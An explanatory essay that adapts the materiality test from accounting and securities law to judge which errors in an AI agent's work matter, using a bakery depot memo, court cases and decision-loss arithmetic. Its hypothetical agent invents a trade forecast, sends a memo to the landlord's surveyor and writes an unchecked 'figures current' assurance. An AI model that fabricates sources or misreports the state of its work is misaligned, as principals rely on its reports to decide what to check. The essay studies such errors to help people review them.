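# Which errors in an AI agent's work are material: the reasonable-user test

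## AI agents' work and the idea of a material error

Materiality is a concept from accounting and securities law. An error or omission in a company's report is material if it is important to a decision that a reasonable reader, usually an investor, would make based on the report. The same idea can help sort the errors AI systems make when they work on someone's behalf, though accountants and judges developed it for a different kind of document, and it fits some cases better than others.

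An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), distinguishes agentic systems by their independence, meaning that they pursue a goal across several steps without a person instructing them at each one. The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent the task and relies on the result. The deliverable is whatever the agent hands over or sends, such as code, a data analysis, a document or an email. Lawyers who draft technology contracts have begun to use "deliverable" in much the same sense, and Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) applies it to software code, reports, analyses, designs and recommendations. The execution trace is a separate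 record of the steps the agent took, which the principal may never open.

### Why a count of errors is not enough

Delegation saves time only if the principal does not have to redo the work. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, writes of a "verification burden". Her point, as Wilkins reports in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), is that people who check a machine's work do not know whether it contains an error, where one might be or what it would look like, so they have no obvious place to stop. Many errors are also silent, meaning that the agent delivers a wrong result with no sign that anything failed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 interactions, the frontier models of that spring had degraded a quarter of the documents' content through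 errors that were few, severe and easy to miss. A principal with half an hour for checking needs to know which errors are worth looking for.

Suppose a bakery company is deciding whether to renew the lease on a delivery depot or to hand its deliveries to an outside carrier, which has quoted £6.20 a delivery. The company asks an agent to work out the depot's cost per delivery from the order database, leaving out cancelled orders, then to write a short memo with a recommendation and email it to the operations director. The agent makes five errors:

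- It misspells the name of the depot's street.
- In an appendix about the vans, it gives the average load as 900 tonnes instead of 900 kilograms.
- It drops the filter on cancelled orders. It therefore divides the depot's yearly cost of £930,000 by 155,000 orders instead of 145,000, and reports £6.00 a delivery where the correct figure is £6.41.
- It cites a trade association's forecast of rising carrier prices, which no association ever published.
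- It sends the memo to a surveyor who shares the director's surname and works for the landlord.

The misspelling doesn't affect the decision. The van load is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but nobody will act on it, because van loads play no part in the choice and 900 tonnes is obviously too much for a van. The dropped filter changes the main figure by about 6 per cent, which is enough to make the depot appear to cost less than the carrier when it costs more. The invented forecast is harder to classify. It is irrelevant if the carrier has fixed its price for the whole period of the lease, but otherwise it could be the reason the director signs. The stray email changes no figure in the memo, but the company would badly want to know about it before naming a rent, because the landlord now knows what the company thinks the depot is worth.

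This memo has five errors, the same number as a memo with five misspellings. A memo whose only error is the filter has just one, but it is plainly worse than the misspelled memo.

Real errors vary just as much in seriousness. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test in which agents build financial spreadsheets, found a payroll-tax payment recorded as money coming in and a loan modelled with 45 quarterly payments instead of 46, omitting the last one. A simple count treats each of these the same as a mislabelled column. Accuracy rates don't show how serious errors are either. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes the *LeTennier* appeal, in which a lawyer who had filed papers with 23 fake citations told the court that 90 per cent of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the invented material.

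### Where the idea comes from

Company accounts are never exactly right either, because they are full of estimates. Accountants needed a principled way to decide which inaccuracies readers should accept, and they based it on the purpose of the report. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, says in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) that financial reports exist to help investors, lenders and other creditors decide whether to provide a company with resources. Under this principle, called decision-usefulness, information is valuable to the extent that it helps its users make decisions.

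The FASB says useful information must be relevant and must faithfully represent what it claims to. A faithful representation need not be accurate in every respect; an estimate can be faithful if the report calls it an estimate and explains its limits. Relevant information is "capable of making a difference in the decisions made by users". The word "capable" was deliberate. An earlier framework, from 1989, had counted information as relevant only if it actually made a difference. The FASB objected that users draw on many sources, so it is hard to tell, even afterwards, how much one item influenced a decision. Anyone judging an agent's memo has the same difficulty in tracing its effect on a decision.

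Materiality is relevance applied to a particular case. Delivery costs are relevant to depot leases in general, but whether an error of 41 pence matters depends on this depot and this carrier's quote. Under the FASB's definition, an omission or misstatement is material if, in the circumstances, it is large enough that correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. This wording dates from 1980. The FASB later replaced it with a text it shared with its international counterpart, then found that the new text conflicted with the definitions that American courts, auditors and the securities regulator were using. In 2015 it proposed to call materiality a legal concept and adopt the Supreme Court's definition. Companies and accountants objected, some because this might imply that only lawyers could judge materiality, others because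 the Court's definition came from antifraud litigation. The FASB returned to the 1980 wording in 2018.

The international counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), revised its definition in the same year. Under the IASB's *Definition of Material* (2018), information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it "could reasonably be expected to influence" what the primary users of a company's accounts decide after reading them. The old definition said only "could influence", and critics had pointed out that almost anything could influence somebody. Some of them wanted "would", but the IASB refused because this change would raise the threshold and might have unintended consequences. The IASB limited the definition to primary users because of a similar concern that "users" alone includes too many people. IPSASB (2025), the board that sets accounting standards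 for public bodies, has since made the same clarification.

"Obscuring" also applies to agents with little change. An agent that finds a fault in the data and mentions it only once, on page 30 of an appendix, has not omitted or misstated it, but the director may still sign the lease without knowing about it.

Securities law uses a definition close to the accountants'. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact missing from a document sent to shareholders is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important when deciding how to vote. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) judged the legal and accounting definitions to be the same in substance.

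### The test for an agent's deliverable

When the test is applied to a deliverable instead of the company's report, an error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable user would consider it important to a decision the deliverable serves. The reasonable user is a hypothetical reader in the principal's position, with the knowledge and care that the position calls for. For the bakery, that is a competent operations director deciding whether to sign a lease, who would consider the dropped filter important but not the misspelt street.

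In one respect the test is easier to apply to agents than to companies. A company publishes one set of accounts for thousands of strangers with different plans, whereas an agent usually works for one principal with a particular purpose. But the instructions may not state that purpose. The FASB holds that only people who understand a company's particular facts can properly judge materiality, and a company's own accountants normally do. An agent given a two-line request may not know what decision depends on the answer. Morgan Lewis advises parties to a contract to define the intended use of a deliverable from the start. The firm's concern is liability, but if the use were stated, anyone judging the errors would also know which decision to consider.

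The analogy is weakest when nobody reads the agent's work. The accounting definition depends on a person who relies on a report to form a judgment. But code can run without anyone reading it, and an email sent to the wrong address does its damage before anyone judges it. In these cases the test has to be applied to an earlier decision, such as whether to deploy the code or let the agent send the email.

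### Size, probability and fault

An error's size alone does not determine whether it is material, although people often use "material" to mean "large". The thousandfold error in the van loads is the largest in the bakery's memo, but it does not matter. *FinVerify* (2026), a study of how to check financial agents, describes a real case of the reverse. Someone asked an agent how a bank's pension expense would respond to lower interest rates. The agent correctly computed −27 + 21 = −6, in millions of dollars, but reported a $6 million increase. The amount is right, but a reader who acts on it will plan for an increase instead of a decrease. Accountants have long held the same view of materiality. The FASB writes that "magnitude by itself" is generally not enough to judge it.

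The money at stake is a better guide to whether an error is material than the size of the numerical slip, but it is not the same as materiality. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), which tested AI models on vague questions from Indian investors, ranks a financial assistant's errors by the money involved. Reversed verdicts and a tax-related credit overstated by 16,484 rupees on a single sale of fund units both rank near the top. Whether 16,484 rupees would matter to a reasonable investor depends on the investor and the sale, and the study did not test its ranking on readers.

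The "substantial likelihood" in the test is the likelihood that a reasonable user would care about an error once it is present, not the likelihood that the error occurs. An agent might misspell a name in every third memo and drop a filter in one memo out of two hundred, but only the dropped filter is material. A principal deciding what to check needs to know both how often an error occurs and whether it is material. When the FRC discusses how many faults an audit firm should tolerate in an AI tool under test, it names the quantity of the faults and their individual significance separately.

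A change in the kind of errors an agent makes can matter as much as a fall in their number. In *MBABench-2.0*, errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13 per cent of the failed attempts by the stronger agents (those built on Claude and GPT models) and 47 per cent of those by the weaker ones. But the stronger agents were no less likely to misread the task or make errors of professional judgment. An agent that misreads the task can produce a well-built answer to a question the principal did not ask, and checking the arithmetic will not catch the mistake.

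Lawyers are most alert to the confusion of materiality with fault. Morgan Lewis considers a vendor that uses AI to build a financial model to specification from flawed data supplied by the customer. The firm proposes that the customer bear the risk, because the customer controlled the data. The model is just as wrong whoever bears the risk, and anyone about to invest based on it has the same reason to care. A lawyer can also be at fault without making a material error. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a US appeals court ruling, *Whiting v. City of Athens*, under which no court paper should contain any citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified. A single unread citation breaches that duty, even if it could not have affected the outcome. The Supreme Court likewise set culpability aside as a separate question when it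 defined materiality.

### Whether anyone has applied the test to agents

A short search in December 2026 found no court, accounting standard or regulator that had applied the reasonable-user test to an AI agent's deliverable, though several have come close.

The closest court case is *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, which the Quebec Superior Court decided in April 2026. An arbitrator had dismissed a claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars in an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown reports that the court did not treat all erroneous references alike. A court must ask what kind of failing occurred, how much it damaged the integrity of the process, and how it affected the award. An award with only "minimal or peripheral" use of AI may stand. In this case, the invented authorities were the only ones supporting the reasoning, and the court annulled the award.

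That reasoning is partly about materiality. But the arbitrator said he had reached his conclusions himself and used the tool afterwards to add authorities. If so, the citations never influenced his decision, and the award might have survived a test that considered only their influence on him. The court's ground was that he had improperly delegated his role. The judge also objected that invented sources, whatever their effect on the outcome, force others to spend "valuable time" looking for "something that does not exist" (quoted in Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision*). English arbitration law might come closer to a test based only on influence. It requires a challenger to show that the tribunal might well have decided differently, and Mayer Brown's lawyers expect that a challenge over fabricated citations could fail if the result would have been identical.

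Among regulators, the FRC comes closest to the reasonable-user test. In one of its worked examples, a tool summarises board minutes for auditors, who must then read the minutes themselves. The firm would tolerate fewer faults in the summaries if the auditors did not have to read the minutes. Tolerance for faults therefore depends on how the summaries are used, as it does under the reasonable-user test. However, the FRC applies this idea to approving a tool for a type of job and offers no test for an individual error in a particular deliverable.

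On contract law, Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers an agent that buys the wrong thing, and suggests that the customer might escape the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a "material effect". That effect is on the bargain between two parties, which is narrower than a user's decision. Researchers who test agents grade errors by severity. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a language model reads the execution trace and scores each error from 0 to 10, with some allowance for context, since deleting a test table can be harmless. The grading instructions concern kinds of failure, such as exposing personal data or destroying records, and do not depend on what the user was about to decide.

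Securities lawyers discuss materiality in relation to what a company must tell its investors about the AI agents it uses, as in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). This is a different question from which errors in an agent's work are material. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the disclosures of the companies involved. Company filings covered two-thirds of the system failures but only 2 per cent of the social harms. This is consistent with a test whose user is an investor, because harm to other people then enters the filings mainly when it becomes a financial risk to the company. A test whose user is the principal can miss harm to outsiders in the same way.

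## The legal thresholds for how important a fact must be

American courts have set different thresholds for materiality in different kinds of dispute. The lowest covers any fact that might matter, and the highest covers only a fact that would have changed the decision. The reasonable-user test borrows the securities-law threshold, which is near the middle.

### The shareholder vote in *TSC*

In February 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of the voting shares of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. National's nominees then took five of the ten seats on TSC's board. In October the board, with National's nominees abstaining, approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred shares and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price. The plan needed the shareholders' approval, so the two companies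 sent them a proxy statement, a document that explains a proposal and asks shareholders for authority to cast their votes. The plan passed. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement had left out material facts.

The companies had disclosed National's stake and its five nominees, but not that National's president chaired TSC's board and another National executive chaired TSC's executive committee. The proxy statement also cited an investment bank's opinion that the terms were fair, partly because shareholders would get a "substantial premium" over the market value of their shares. The bank had since explained that it valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, but the proxy statement omitted this and listed their market price of $5.25. Holders of TSC's common shares stood to gain 22 per cent at the listed prices, but only 2 per cent with the warrants at $3.50. The companies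 replied that TSC's shares had already risen on news of the deal. At the prices of early October, when they set the terms, the premium was 14 per cent even with the warrants at $3.50.

A federal appeals court held the omissions material without a trial. It treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought "might" included mere possibilities, however unlikely, and instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important.

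The Court did not want to set the threshold too high, because the rule exists so that shareholders can make an informed choice, and nobody can determine with certainty afterwards how a vote would have gone. It wanted the doubts that often arise about how much a missing fact mattered to be resolved in favour of the shareholders, because the rule is meant to prevent harm and management controls what goes into the statement. The Court also did not want to set the threshold too low, because managers who could be liable for any small omission may protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", which makes it harder to decide well.

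Northway therefore did not have to prove that the missing facts would have changed anyone's vote. A fact is material if it would have had actual significance in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. If a shareholder learned that the warrants were worth a third less than their listed price, weighed that and voted for the sale anyway, their value could still be material.

Northway did not win outright under this test. The companies had disclosed the 34 per cent stake and the five nominees, so the Court found that reasonable people could disagree about whether the two chairmanships added anything important. It left that question, and the question of the premium, for a trial. But it said that if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees, it would have held that omission material without a trial, even if it was uncertain whether National controlled TSC.

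No court or regulator has put a number on "substantial likelihood". In *Materiality In Review*, a securities lawyer's analysis of the case law, Terrell (2021) accepts that a 35 or 40 per cent chance could be called substantial in ordinary English, but concludes that the Court probably meant more than 50 per cent, since it preferred "would" to "might" and in a later case wrote "substantially likely" instead. That percentage would be the chance that a reasonable investor would find the fact important, which can be much higher than the chance that the investor would then decide differently. Nearly every house buyer would want to know that the roof is ten years older than the seller said, though most might buy the house anyway.

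### Lower and higher thresholds

Courts use a lower threshold for lies told to officials. In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), the U.S. government was trying to take away the citizenship of Juozas Kungys, who had given a false date and place of birth when he applied for it in 1954. The Supreme Court held that a false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the official decision. The lie need not have made a wrong decision more likely than not. Suppose the truth had some chance of prompting an investigation, and the investigation had some chance of uncovering a reason to refuse citizenship. The Court thought it would make little difference whether these chances were 51 per cent each or even 30 per cent each, although two chances of 30 per cent multiply to only 9 per cent. The lie also need not have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual section *1748.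 Elements Of Perjury -- Materiality* applies the same test to perjury and treats potential interference with a grand jury's line of inquiry as enough.

Three of the eight justices who took part thought that Kungys's false birth date fell short of this low threshold. They found no evidence that his true date and place of birth affected his eligibility, or that the truth would predictably have led officials to other facts that did. The government also had to prove its case by clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence, so the Court combined a low threshold with a high standard of proof. The combination is different in securities cases, where the Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a model jury instruction revised in December 2025, keeps the *TSC* test but requires an investor to prove materiality only on the balance of probabilities.

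Patent law has moved to a higher threshold. If a patent applicant deliberately hides a material earlier invention or publication from the patent office, a court can refuse to enforce the whole patent. A 1977 patent office rule defined "material" in almost the same words as *TSC*, with a "reasonable examiner" in place of the reasonable shareholder, and the courts adopted it. The Federal Circuit's *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011) cites an estimate that 80 per cent of patent infringement cases came to include an accusation of such concealment. It also describes how applicants protected themselves by disclosing everything they could find, which made it harder for examiners to find the documents that mattered. One applicant submitted 900 documents without indicating which were the most relevant.

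The Federal Circuit first tried to solve the problem by requiring stronger proof of intent to deceive, but the problem continued. In *Therasense* it raised the threshold for materiality as well. A withheld document is now material only if the patent office would have refused a claim had it known about the document. Lawyers call this but-for materiality. Only six of the eleven judges joined that part of the opinion.

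The patent office's experience is good evidence that the avalanche the Supreme Court feared can happen, because it happened under the Court's own wording. But the wording wasn't the only cause. In 1992 the patent office adopted an even broader definition of materiality, and for some years courts had accepted mere negligence as proof of intent to deceive. An applicant who left something out could lose the whole patent and sometimes related ones, while the Federal Circuit's opinion describes no penalty for disclosing too much. Under those incentives, a moderately worded threshold might have led to just as much over-disclosure. The Federal Circuit took its evidence of over-disclosure from briefs and position papers, and nobody had compared how much applicants disclosed under different thresholds.

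The last of the rival tests relies on evidence of how the recipient actually behaves. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for poor and disabled people, for counselling by mostly unlicensed staff. The law against false claims for government money defines "material" in the same words as *Kungys*, but the Court called the standard "demanding" and looked to the recipient's likely or actual behaviour. If the government consistently refuses to pay claims when contractors have broken a certain requirement, that is evidence that the requirement is material, but if it regularly pays such claims in full despite knowing of the violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not.

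The Court said that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. At the hearing, the government's lawyers accepted that on their view a health contractor could be liable for failing to disclose that it used foreign staplers, if the contract required American ones. The Court rejected this view. It also said that a requirement can be material without the label. A contractor that supplies guns should know that they have to shoot, even if the contract doesn't say so. A principal's written instructions to an agent should be treated similarly. They are good evidence of what the principal cares about, but a breach of one can be trivial, and the agent can make a serious error that none of them covers.

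### Uncertain facts and fixed cut-offs

The tests so far are easiest to apply to settled facts, such as who chairs a board, and harder to apply to events that may never happen. Basic Incorporated denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger, then announced one in December 1978 at $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree in principle on the price and structure of the deal.

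In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to draw a line there. It adopted an earlier appeals court's approach, in which the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers are signs that a merger is probable. Its magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price. A merger that is still fairly unlikely can therefore be material if it would be important enough to the company. One argument for the company's rule was that news of tentative talks would mislead investors, but the Court replied that investors can understand that mergers fall through. It accepted that a fixed rule is easier to follow, but reasoned that materiality depends on the facts of each case, so a rule based on any single fact is bound to cover too much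 or too little. Terrell reads the decision as applying to uncertain events in general, since the earlier case concerned exploratory drilling for minerals.

A drug company proposed a different cut-off in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from a product called Zicam. It had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell, but it told the market that such reports were "completely unfounded and misleading". When investors sued, Matrixx argued that reports of side effects could not be material until they were numerous enough to establish a statistically significant risk. The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011) explains that doctors and regulators sometimes act on evidence that is not statistically significant,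 so reasonable investors may too. But a report that someone fell ill after taking a drug does not by itself show that the drug was the cause, and the Court required something more, which could come from the source, content or context of the reports.

The decision in *Matrixx* is directly relevant to agents that analyse data. An agent told to report only statistically significant results could leave out a pattern of failures that a reasonable user would want to hear about. A fixed tolerance, such as ignoring any discrepancy under 5 per cent, has the same weakness, though it can still be a sensible way to decide where to look first.

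### A stale data source

Suppose the bakery's agent leaves out the cancelled orders this time and reports a depot cost of £6.41 a delivery. The carrier has quoted £6.20, so the agent recommends the carrier. But the agent took its figures from a copy of the order database that stopped updating two months ago, and the memo doesn't mention this. The depot costs £930,000 a year, and the agent counted 145,000 orders a year. At 150,000 orders, the depot would cost the same per delivery as the carrier. So if orders have risen by more than about 3.4 per cent since the copy stopped updating, and stay that high, the recommendation is wrong, assuming the depot's total cost doesn't change.

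Under the appeals court's "might" test the missing warning is plainly material, as a warning about almost any of the memo's assumptions would be. It is also material under *Kungys*, because a director who knew the age of the data would naturally ask for a fresh count, which could easily reverse the recommendation. It is probably material under *TSC* too. The margin is thin, the lease is a long commitment and a new count would take minutes, so a competent director would want to know the data's age before deciding, even if the carrier turned out to be the better choice. If the memo had a table headed "orders to 30 September", the missing warning would be less clearly material, because the director would already have the information in another form, like the *TSC* shareholders who knew about National's nominees.

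The tests give different results if the carrier has quoted £5.90 instead. Orders would then have to be nearly 9 per cent higher to justify keeping the depot. Suppose that, judging by past years, the chance of such a rise is about one in ten. That chance is close to the 9 per cent implied by the 30 per cent chances in *Kungys*, so the omission might still be material under that test. Under *TSC*, read together with *Basic*, it probably isn't. If orders had risen by 10 per cent, the carrier would cost the bakery only about £11,000 a year more than the depot, and a reasonable director would not give much weight to a small chance of a loss that size.

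Under *Therasense*, nobody can decide whether the omission was material without the missing data. If the fresh count shows 146,450 orders a year, the depot costs £6.35 a delivery, so the £6.20 carrier is still cheaper and the omission was immaterial. If it shows 152,250, the depot costs £6.11 and the omission was material, provided the director would have followed the figures. Under *TSC*, the verdict does not depend on the result of the count. The Ninth Circuit instructs jurors to judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement, so a lucky result afterwards does not excuse the omission, and an unforeseeable jump in orders does not make it worse.

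Under *Escobar*, the director's past decisions are evidence of what matters to the director. If the director has approved several memos that openly stated their data were two months old, that is strong evidence that the age of the data doesn't matter to this director. If the director sent one back last spring because its figures were a month old, that is evidence that it does. In *Escobar*, government payments counted as strong evidence only if the government actually knew of the breach, so approval of earlier memos that concealed the age of their data doesn't show whether the age matters.

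| Threshold | Carrier quotes £6.20 | Carrier quotes £5.90 |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable person might consider it important (rejected in *TSC*) | Material | Material |
| Natural tendency to influence (*Kungys*) | Material | Arguably material |
| Substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important (*TSC*, with *Basic*) | Probably material | Probably immaterial |
| Would have changed the outcome (*Therasense*) | Material if orders exceed 150,000 | Material if orders exceed about 157,600 |
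| Recipient's likely or actual behaviour (*Escobar*) | Depends on how the director has treated data known to be old | The same |

### What an agent should flag

An agent deciding whether to mention the stale data cannot use the but-for test, because it doesn't know what the fresh count would be. If it could get the fresh count, it should use that, and there would be no need for a warning.

The *Kungys* threshold is too low for an agent's work. The bakery memo may depend on dozens of assumptions about fuel, wages, repairs and the weather, and most of them are capable of influencing the decision. The low threshold works better in court because materiality comes up only after someone has knowingly told an official something false. An agent would have to apply it to every assumption in every memo, and the director would soon have too much to read, like the patent examiner with 900 documents.

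The *TSC* threshold and the Supreme Court's rule for doubtful cases both suit the agent better. The agent chooses what goes into the memo, as management chose what went into the proxy statement, and the director may be able to learn that the data are old only by opening the execution trace. So when the agent is unsure whether a reasonable director would care, it should give the warning. By the reasoning in *Basic*, an unlikely problem deserves a mention if it could commit the company to the wrong ten-year lease, but not if the company could switch carriers next month at no cost.

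Resolving doubts this way will produce some unnecessary warnings, so their order and prominence matter. Terrell cites a district court case about shareholder documents, which held that the more material a fact is, the more prominently a company should disclose it. The bakery's agent could put the age of the data next to the £6.41 figure and list its less important assumptions briefly at the end. The patent applicant who submitted 900 documents would have caused less trouble by marking the ten that mattered.

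Unlike a company's managers, an agent faces no liability, but the people who configure it can put similar pressure on it. If the bakery complains about every missing warning and never about a needless one, whoever sets up the agent has good reason to make it warn about everything. Better-worded instructions won't help much unless the bakery also starts objecting to needless warnings.

### What a reviewer should send back

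A reviewer, unlike the agent, can often find out the truth. If a colleague of the director checks the bakery memo and notices the stale data, a fresh count will show whether the recommendation stands. Sending work back takes time, so it should require a stronger reason than adding a sentence of warning does. The Federal Circuit used similar reasoning when it said that the remedy should be in proportion to the violation. The reviewer can correct the figure and pass the memo on if the recommendation still stands, but the agent has to redo the memo if the fresh count reverses it.

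The Supreme Court's main objection to a but-for test is also weaker here. The Court had in mind a vote that many shareholders had already cast, and nobody could reconstruct what they would have done. The bakery's decision belongs to one director who has not yet made it, so the reviewer can ask the director. If the director is unavailable and there are no fresh data, the reviewer knows no more than the agent did and should fall back on the *TSC* threshold.

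The but-for test needs one exception. In *Therasense* the court held that some misconduct, such as filing an unmistakably false affidavit, is material even if the patent would have been granted without it. It reasoned that people seldom go to great lengths to deceive the patent office unless they expect the lie to make a difference. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to an agent, which can write "figures current as of today" in a memo without having checked and without any plan to deceive. But reviewers use such assurances to decide what they can leave unchecked, and a false one gives them reason to doubt the others in the memo. That is a reason to send the memo back even if updating the figures changes nothing.

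## Measuring an error by its effect on a decision

If the bakery hires the £5.90 carrier when orders have risen by 10 per cent, it loses £11,000 a year. This is a decision loss, the difference in outcome between the choice a principal makes using an erroneous deliverable and the choice they would have made using a correct one. Calculating it is a way to quantify decision-usefulness.

The calculation needs a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the principal. In a simple business decision the number can be the profit. Then:

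decision loss = U(best choice given the truth) − U(choice made on the deliverable)

Both terms are evaluated at the true figure because the company's profit depends on it, even though the principal chooses by the reported one. The loss is never negative, since no choice does better than the best one, and it is zero whenever the principal makes the best choice despite the error.

If the deliverable is a forecast, "the truth" should mean a sound forecast rather than the actual outcome. A bad year can follow a sound forecast without the deliverable containing an error. For simplicity, the examples below assume that a sound forecast would have been exactly right.

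### The value of information and the cost of a bad forecast

Decision theorists have long used much the same subtraction to value information. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, consider a policy that would halve air pollution from transport. The authorities will adopt it if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The model predicts 375, so they don't adopt it. If the true number is 450, learning it gains nothing, because the decision stays the same. But if it is 600, learning it would lead them to adopt the policy, for a gain of 100 strokes prevented beyond the 500 that justify its cost.

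The gain from learning the truth equals the loss from acting without it. But people usually calculate the value of information before they know the truth, so they average the gain over all the values the truth might take. This average helps a principal decide whether a check is worth doing, while the loss in a single case measures the harm a particular error did. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the same distinction, using one function for a signal's average value and another for its value in a single instance.

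A machine learning model's errors can also be measured by their effect on a decision. A delivery company might train a model to predict travel times and feed the predictions to a program that picks the routes. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, objected that engineers usually train such models to predict accurately, without regard to the choice of route. They proposed scoring a prediction by the true cost of the decision it leads to, minus the cost of the best decision.

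In their simplest example, someone must choose the cheaper of two roads, and the model fits a straight line to each road's past costs. Lines fitted in the usual way followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so under some conditions the model picked the more expensive road. When they instead fitted the lines to minimise the cost of wrong decisions, the lines looked nothing like the data but crossed in the right place, and the model picked the cheaper road every time.

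Elmachtoub and Grigas' loss also stays the same if the model multiplies every predicted cost by the same positive number. If an agent overstates the prices of two rival carriers by 10 per cent each, the bakery still picks the cheaper one. But the same overstatement can change the decision if the principal compares the agent's figure with a fixed amount, such as the known cost of a launch.

### A product launch

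Suppose a launch costs $400,000, and the principal will go ahead if the agent's revenue forecast exceeds that cost. Not launching earns nothing.

In case A, the agent reports revenue of $900,000 when the true figure is $600,000, an error of 50 per cent. The principal launches and makes $200,000. A correct report would have led to the same launch and profit, so the decision loss is zero.

In case B, the agent reports $420,000 when the true figure is $380,000, an error of 11 per cent. The principal launches and loses $20,000. With a correct report, the principal would not have launched, so the decision loss is 0 − (380,000 − 400,000), or $20,000.

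In case C, the agent reports $900,000 when the truth is $100,000. The principal launches, and the decision loss is $300,000.

The size of an error, whether it changes the decision, and the size of the resulting loss are therefore separate. The error in case A is much larger than the one in case B, but only the one in case B changes the decision. The errors in cases B and C both change it, but the one in case C costs 15 times as much. The principal sees the same $900,000 figure in cases A and C, so they can't tell from the figure alone which error the agent has made.

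The size of an error is still useful to know. An error changes this decision only if the cost of the launch lies between the reported revenue and the true revenue, so the loss can't exceed the gap between the two. The error in case B could never have caused a loss of more than $40,000, whatever the launch cost.

The principal can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to check a figure. Suppose the $900,000 has a one in ten chance of being a case C error and is otherwise correct. A check would save $300,000 one time in ten, so a principal who cares only about average profit should pay up to $30,000 for it.

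Errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose the agent also supplies the cost, and reports it as $430,000 in case B. The principal compares $420,000 with $430,000 and rightly decides not to launch. If a reviewer then corrects only the cost, the principal launches and loses $20,000.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, found that missing facts depend on each other in a similar way. They built 43 planning tasks in which an agent has to ask a person for facts that the records lack, and used an optimisation program to calculate how much each fact matters to the plan. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but it matters once the agent knows the other missing facts. A rule that the first vehicle must return by 10:00 matters a lot by itself but hardly at all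 once the agent knows the rest.

Another of their tasks shows how a figure can be wrong without decision loss. An agent plans a blend of sweets without knowing today's price of glucose syrup. It expects a profit of $3,250 when the most the factory can make is $2,800, but the correct price would not change the best blend. If it lacks the price of maltose instead, it expects $5,110 and may choose the wrong blend. Only the maltose price is worth asking about when choosing a blend, though the factory's owner may want to know about the $450 shortfall for other reasons.

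### When the agent does not know the cost

The principal knows what the launch costs, but the agent may not. Suppose the agent thinks the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $300,000 and $700,000.

In case A, launching is right as long as the cost is below $600,000. If the cost is between $600,000 and $700,000, which is a quarter of the range, the principal launches when it shouldn't and loses the amount above $600,000. That loss averages $50,000, so the expected loss is a quarter of that, or $12,500. In case B, the error changes the decision only if the cost is between $380,000 and $420,000, which is a tenth of the range. The average loss there is $20,000, so the expected loss is $2,000. The error in case A is now worse than the one in case B, although it did no harm when the cost was $400,000.

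| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $900,000 | $420,000 | $900,000 |
| True revenue | $600,000 | $380,000 | $100,000 |
| Error as a share of the truth | 50% | 11% | 800% |
| Loss if the launch costs $400,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Costs at which the error changes the decision | $600,000 to $900,000 | $380,000 to $420,000 | $100,000 to $900,000 |
| Expected loss if the cost is uniform between $300,000 and $700,000 | $12,500 | $2,000 | $400,000 |

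*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) analyses almost the same problem, with an investor who can pay a fixed amount for a share of a start-up's uncertain profits. The paper shows that if every possible cost gets equal weight, the total loss is proportional to the square of the error. Doubling the error doubles both the chance that it changes the decision and the average loss when it does. So someone who knows nothing about the cost has a good reason to judge a forecast by its squared error, a standard measure of accuracy. But this error is measured in dollars, so the percentages in the table can mislead.

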